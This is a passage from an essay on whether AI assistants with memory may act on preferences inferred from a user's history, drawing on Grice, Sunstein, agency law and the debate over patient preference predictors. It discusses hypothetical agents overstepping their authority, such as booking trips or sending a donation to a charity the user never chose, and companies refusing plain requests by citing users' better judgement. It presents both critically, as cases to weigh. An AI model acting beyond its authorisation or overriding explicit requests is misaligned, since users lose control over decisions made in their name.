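| Time | Night | 7:30 or later | Usually 7:00 | 7:30 or later |
| Restaurant | – | – | Trattoria | Trattoria, if it is lively |
| Party size | – | – | Two (probability 0.38) | Ask |

If a user with a $50 dinner budget asks for a restaurant costing up to $80 for one dinner, the $50 limit should apply again next time. Saving "User spends up to $80 on dinner" would wrongly record a one-time exception as a lasting preference.

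Weighing every source as evidence would not guarantee this order. Suppose each of ten independent past bookings multiplies the odds that the user wants somewhere quiet by 1.5. Together they favour quiet by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If the system treats the word "lively" in a request as favouring a lively place by only 20 to 1, the bookings outweigh the request. A fixed order prevents this, and agents seem to need one, since those in iPrefBench made more mistakes when a request contradicted a habit.

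A lower-ranked source can still give the assistant reason to raise a conflict with the user. If someone with a recorded shellfish allergy asks for a table at an oyster bar, the assistant should mention the allergy before booking. If a user whose custom instructions describe them as vegetarian has ordered steak every week since spring, the assistant should ask whether the instructions are out of date and leave any change to the user.

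Any such order depends on keeping the sources separate. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complains that the new summary disrupted saved memories they had been using as "a lightweight configuration layer". This is one person's experience, but if a system merges the user's rules and its own inferences into one text, the model reading it may be unable to determine which sentences take priority. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list of saved memories, and users can still write their own rules separately in custom instructions.

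## Whether an inferred preference speaks for the user

Giving inferred preferences the lowest priority resolves conflicts, but often nothing conflicts with them. If a user who has written no rules types "Book dinner for tomorrow night", the assistant may choose the restaurant from the profile alone. On one view, the profile gives the user more of a say by supplying what they would have said with more time or skill, while the opposing view is that it substitutes a prediction for the user's own instructions.

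### The case that memory restores the user's voice

No instruction is complete by itself. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people understand each other by assuming the speaker is trying to cooperate. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, though the passer-by said neither. Grice also held that speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. Someone who repeated their dietary rules every time they asked their partner to book a table would be giving too much information.

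People have to explain everything to an assistant without memory, and there is a respectable argument that sparing them this effort also respects their freedom. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, points out that people often prefer to leave a choice to someone else. They may be busy, lack information or fear regretting the result. An institution that makes them choose anyway overrides that preference, which is a form of paternalism. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* says that the demand such choices make on people's limited attention is itself an intrusion on autonomy.

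Sunstein argues that whether to make people choose depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. The same two factors determine whether an assistant should ask about a booking. A single default causes many errors when people's needs differ, but data about past choices can be used to set a different default for each person. In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book, Doerfler imagines Amazon choosing people's toilet paper and Netflix choosing their films unless they override the choice. An agent that books the trattoria and lets the user cancel works in the same way.

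Inferred preferences should help most when people struggle to write complete instructions. Agents in PersonaCUABench met far fewer of the original requirements when simulated users put tasks in their own words. Fluent writers could recover some of that loss by typing more, but people who find writing difficult might need the assistant to fill the gaps. The agents had no memory, so the test measures the size of the problem but not how much memory would help.

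Sunstein's own evidence limits the argument. When he asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses their past choices to buy things for them, most preferred to choose for themselves. If it is paternalistic to make people choose when they would rather not, it must be at least as objectionable to choose for people who want to do it themselves. Sunstein also accepts that choosing helps people learn and develop preferences, which a default can prevent.

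Grice's account also covers only what a speaker expects the listener to work out. Someone who types "my usual restaurant" knows that the assistant has their bookings and relies on it to look there. But a user who doesn't know that their profile contains "User prefers quiet restaurants" can't have meant "somewhere quiet" by leaving it out. Grice noted that speakers can cancel an implication, as when someone who mentions a nearby garage adds that it may be closed, but a user can't cancel an assumption they don't know about.

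Friends usually have a fair idea of what they know about each other. Gaertner adds that a friend, unlike a log, forgets, misremembers and checks in. Checking in matters most here because it shows the user what the other party has assumed.

### The case that it replaces the voice

By giving an instruction, a user both shows what they want and decides what the agent should do. A user who types "somewhere lively" has decided what kind of place the agent should book, even if their history suggests they would enjoy a quiet one more. An inference from that history only predicts what they would decide. Even an accurate prediction doesn't give the agent the right to decide for them, just as a pollster who could predict someone's vote with 99% accuracy would have no right to fill in their ballot.

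The user's authorisation makes an agent's action count as the user's own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an authorised agent exercises the user's authority and needs no separate entitlement, so a website that blocks the agent in effect blocks the user. It also notes that agency law, which governs people who act for others, defines when a delegate oversteps. A travel agent who correctly guesses that a client would like Lisbon and buys the tickets without asking has overstepped, even if the client enjoys the trip.

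*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is mainly about robots, uses the term "consent inference problem" for the question of whether a person has implicitly consented when a machine infers their goals and acts without a request. It cites an experiment with 373 people in which a robot's competence was the main reason they trusted it with tasks. The paper warns that people may hand over authority because a machine seems capable, without considering what they have agreed to. A run of good guesses could therefore make the next one seem authorised when it isn't.

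Some preferences also form only when a person makes the choice. Someone who has not decided whether to spend their birthday with family or friends has no existing preference for a model to infer. If an assistant acts on a prediction, it might match what they would have decided, but they would lose the chance to think about it.

This argument goes too far if it rules out every inference. A secretary who books an aisle seat because the boss always takes one is doing the job well, and few bosses would feel that the secretary had wrongly spoken for them. The boss gave the secretary general authority to arrange travel and expected them to use what they knew. The argument does show that inferring a preference accurately doesn't give someone this authority, but it leaves open how specific the authority has to be.

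### Predicting what patients would choose

Medical ethicists have debated the same issue in more detail, because doctors regularly treat people who can't say what they want. Few patients leave written instructions, so a relative or other surrogate usually decides for them. Under the usual standard, substituted judgement, the surrogate should choose as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. A better predictor helps only with the factual question.

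Surrogates, who make medical decisions for patients who can't, often misjudge what those patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about imagined illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers incorrectly about a third of the time.

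*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposed a patient preference predictor. A survey of 110 to 130 questions would record people's age, education, religion and other characteristics, along with the treatment they would want in various situations. Each situation would specify the burden of treatment, the likely outcomes and how long they would last, and how impaired the patient's thinking already was.

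A statistical model would then predict what individual patients would want. For example, it might predict whether a 57-year-old woman with a college education would want treatment if she were unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. Rid and Wendler intended the predictor for cases in which both the patient's wishes and the best medical option are unclear.

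One objection to inferring preferences concerns the kind of evidence used. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, asks which facts about a person may count. Most people would accept religion as relevant to end-of-life care. But suppose that preferring American football to basketball predicted the same choices. Letting that preference decide whether someone receives treatment seems wrong, because it isn't central to who they are. Better accuracy doesn't answer this objection, since the football preference would be in the model precisely because it improved accuracy.

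*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tries to meet the objection by using evidence from the patient. It proposes training a language model on a person's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and perhaps purchases. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to make the decision, and how certain they would be. Ideally, the patient would give permission in advance and could exclude sources, such as old social media posts that no longer reflect their views.

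Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a prototype built by other researchers predicted patients' preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy. That is about as good as a surrogate or slightly better, though different studies used different questions. It is a promising start, especially for patients who have no relatives to consult.

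Critics also object that a model can't understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors don't require relatives to understand them either. If a relative had recently heard the patient say what treatment they would want, doctors would take that seriously even if the relative couldn't explain why the patient wanted it. This is a good reply to the demand for understanding, but the example is less helpful to the case for prediction than it looks, because the relative is passing on what the patient said, which is closer to delivering an instruction than to guessing one.

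Mainz (2022) objects in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* that people may also care how others predict their preferences. Someone might want the right treatment but not want a program to work it out from their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let such people decline the predictor. That solves the problem for anyone asked in time, but it implies that permission matters separately from accuracy.

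Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against personalised patient preference predictors (P4s). If the patient's writings contain relevant statements, doctors and relatives can read them and don't need a prediction. If the writings contain nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, but its output still appears to come from the patient. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own statements and shows them word for word, with the date, source and context.

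The dilemma is less convincing when many small pieces of evidence add up, as restaurant bookings do. But the proposal would work well for an assistant, which could show the user's original message about the mother's hearing instead of the note about quiet restaurants.

Patients seem fairly open to prediction. In a survey that Sharadin cites, 78.9% wanted doctors to use such data if it would make surrogates more accurate. Most of these wanted their families to receive the prediction as advice. Only 7% of all respondents wanted doctors to follow it even if their family objected.

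### Where the comparison fails

Doctors have a strong reason to predict a patient's choice when nobody can ask the patient, whereas an assistant's user can usually answer in seconds. A doctor who relied on a prediction to spare a conscious patient a conversation would be disregarding someone able to decide, and the patient could fairly complain even if the prediction was right.

The comparison is closer when the user cannot be reached. Suppose an airline cancels a flight at 3 a.m. while the user is asleep, and the last seat on the next flight will sell within minutes. An agent that books the seat is exercising something like substituted judgement. As with the patient, advance permission would make the decision much easier to defend.

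Users can also object after an assistant acts on an inferred preference. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that no method can establish for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, but a traveller can tell an assistant whether it guessed correctly. The chance to object makes guessing safer when the assistant's actions are reversible. But because the user can be asked, there is also no excuse for leaving a guess in the profile for months without checking it.

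Another difference is that users keep changing, and an agent can influence how they change. Substituted judgement relies on the values a patient held when they could last decide, which the predictor can't alter. But a user who lets an agent choose every restaurant may never find out that they like Ethiopian food.

Earp and colleagues report that other ethicists have proposed using a predictor to draft an advance directive while the person can still edit and approve it. This idea from the medical debate carries over well to AI assistants. The person's approval turns the prediction into an instruction, as it does when Promptile users check suggested text before sending it.

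*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar step for agents, in which a model predicts which actions a user would authorise and groups them so the user can approve several at once. This could save a lot of time, but one click on a list of ten actions is weak consent if the user reads only the first three.

### Which version of the user to serve

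An assistant that perfectly predicts what a user will do can still serve them badly, because people often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose owners want to make its users better off but can observe only how much they use it.

A simplified example shows the difficulty. Suppose someone opens a video app to watch one clip, which is worth 5 units to them on reflection. After each clip they feel an urge to watch another, and they give in with probability p. Each extra clip costs them 1 unit because they would rather be asleep. On average they watch p / (1 − p) extra clips, so the value of a session is:

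5 − p / (1 − p)

| Chance of giving in (p) | Average clips watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 |

If the company makes the clips more tempting and p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, people watch more than twice as much and get a quarter of the benefit. At 0.9, anyone who can foresee the result would do better to delete the app. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's fuller model also produces both long sessions of little value and rising use that ends when people suddenly quit. They also show that greater use sometimes makes people happier, so the platform can't simply treat it as a sign that people are worse off.

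If a user ordered pizza late at night on 20 of the last 30 evenings, an agent with access to their food-delivery account could reasonably predict that they would accept another one tonight. But if the user has messaged a friend that they want to stop, the order history and the message point to different preferences. The message isn't automatically the better guide, since people also tell their friends about plans they don't much care about.

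An explicit instruction can be impulsive too. If the user types "order me a pizza", the agent should normally order it, since adults are entitled to make unwise choices about their own dinner. That entitlement doesn't justify starting the order unprompted, because the agent has no instruction and the user's habit is poor evidence of what they want on reflection. An inference therefore needs more support than an instruction to justify the same order.

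Behaviour can also reflect beliefs that nobody should help to perpetuate. Sharadin imagines finding that victims of long-term domestic abuse refuse comfort care more often because they believe they deserve to suffer. Acting on an accurate prediction of their choices could still be wrong.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They dispute that preferences adequately represent what people value and that acting rationally means satisfying as many preferences as possible. They argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and negotiated by the people affected. One such standard might forbid an assistant from encouraging a habit that its user is trying to break, even if the habit accurately predicts what the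 user will order next.

This is a convincing answer to the pizza problem, but it can't replace preferences altogether. A standard for good assistants can rule out some bookings, but it doesn't determine whether to book a trattoria or a sushi bar. Relying on such a standard also gives its writers a good deal of power. A company could refuse plain requests by claiming to serve the user's better judgement, and the user would again lose control.

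### A middle position

Both sides can accept that people may delegate a choice. A middle position based on this is that an assistant can legitimately act on an inference if the user authorised that kind of inference, can see the inference, and would endorse it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that authorisation for AI agents acting inside people's online accounts should be explicit, limited to particular tasks, and easy to revoke, with extra confirmation for risky actions and a log of what the agent did. By that standard, leaving memory on because it was on by default authorises very little. A user who wrote "choose restaurants from my past bookings, but ask before paying a deposit" would have authorised one kind of inference and set a limit on it.

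Many people would probably welcome such limits. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey covering 45 everyday and work situations, found that people distinguish how much of a task an AI does from who has the final say. In written answers, participants tended to want the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

The second condition requires that the user see the inference while they can still change the result. A message stating the assumption is often enough, but not when the assistant has used the inference to remove restaurants that the user never saw.

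The third condition has a more basic weakness because it relies on predicting whether the user would endorse an inference, and the system that made the inference may also make that prediction. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) aims to learn which data people would let an agent share, then enforce the predicted preferences. If the system also predicts whether it has the user's permission, the user may end up making no decisions.

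Real answers from the user are better evidence, but it takes many of them to establish much. A user who has accepted all ten of the inferred bookings they reviewed might still reject up to 26% in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. After 30 acceptances in a row, the limit is about 10%. An unopened notification shouldn't count as an acceptance. Even genuine approval is weaker evidence if the assistant has spent months shaping the user's tastes.

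Applying all three conditions to every detail would take more effort than giving instructions. It makes more sense for users to authorise kinds of inference, and for the conditions to be stricter where mistakes are harder to undo.

### A usual restaurant

A user who types "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" has authorised the agent to look through past bookings, because the request makes no sense otherwise. "Usual" refers to the place they visit most, so the agent doesn't need to know whether they love the food or go out of habit. If the confirmation names the restaurant and cancellation is free, the user can see what the agent inferred and reject it. The agent still has to ask for the time and party size.

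"Book dinner for tomorrow night" is less clear because it doesn't mention past choices, but booking the trattoria is still defensible if the assistant states its assumption and cancellation is free. The replacement argument is weak for an ordinary Thursday, when most people would be glad not to choose, but stronger for an anniversary, when it may matter that the user picked the place.

### A donation chosen from past giving

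In December, a user types, "Give $200 to charity before the end of the year." Their history contains three gifts to a cancer charity and one to a food bank. The half-count formula gives the cancer charity a probability of 0.70. But all three gifts sponsored a colleague's charity runs, so the user may have given more out of loyalty to the colleague than interest in cancer research.

The user has authorised a gift and an amount. They have left the recipient open, perhaps because they don't want to choose, and Sunstein's argument supports respecting that. But wanting someone else to choose well is different from wanting them to guess what you would choose. People who give to a charitable fund, for example, rely on its managers to judge where the money will do good. An agent that sends $200 to the cancer charity because of the log neither follows the user's decision nor makes a careful judgement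 of its own.

Showing the user the inference afterwards doesn't help much if the charity already has the money. Even a correct guess may deprive the user of the fulfilment of deciding whom to help. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that people who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. One question a year takes little effort to answer, so the agent should ask, perhaps offering both past recipients and a few alternatives.

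By contrast, the agent can keep making a monthly payment to a charity without predicting anything, because the user chose the charity and can stop the payments.

### A reply in the user's style

Suppose a friend writes that her father is in hospital and she will miss Thursday's dinner. An agent with years of the user's messages could write a convincing reply. Earp and colleagues cite a language model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work whose answers to new questions were very similar to his own. But as Marchegiani points out, resembling someone's style doesn't show that the content reflects what they want. "Let me know if you need anything" might sound exactly like the user and still offer help the user can't give this month.

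The three conditions also leave out the friend. The user might authorise automatic replies, read them all and approve of every word, while the friend believes that the user thought about her father and wrote to her. That belief may matter more to her than the wording. For messages to other people, the middle position should therefore also require that the reply not mislead the recipient about who wrote it in a way that matters to them. Someone who receives "7:30 works for me" would rarely care who wrote it, as long as the user is free then.

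A draft that sounds like the user is one of the best examples of how memory can help someone who finds typing slow or painful to express themselves. In a draft to a friend, they could remove an offer of help, add a line about the friend's father and send the message themselves. The friend would then receive what the user wanted to tell her, even though the user didn't type most of it.
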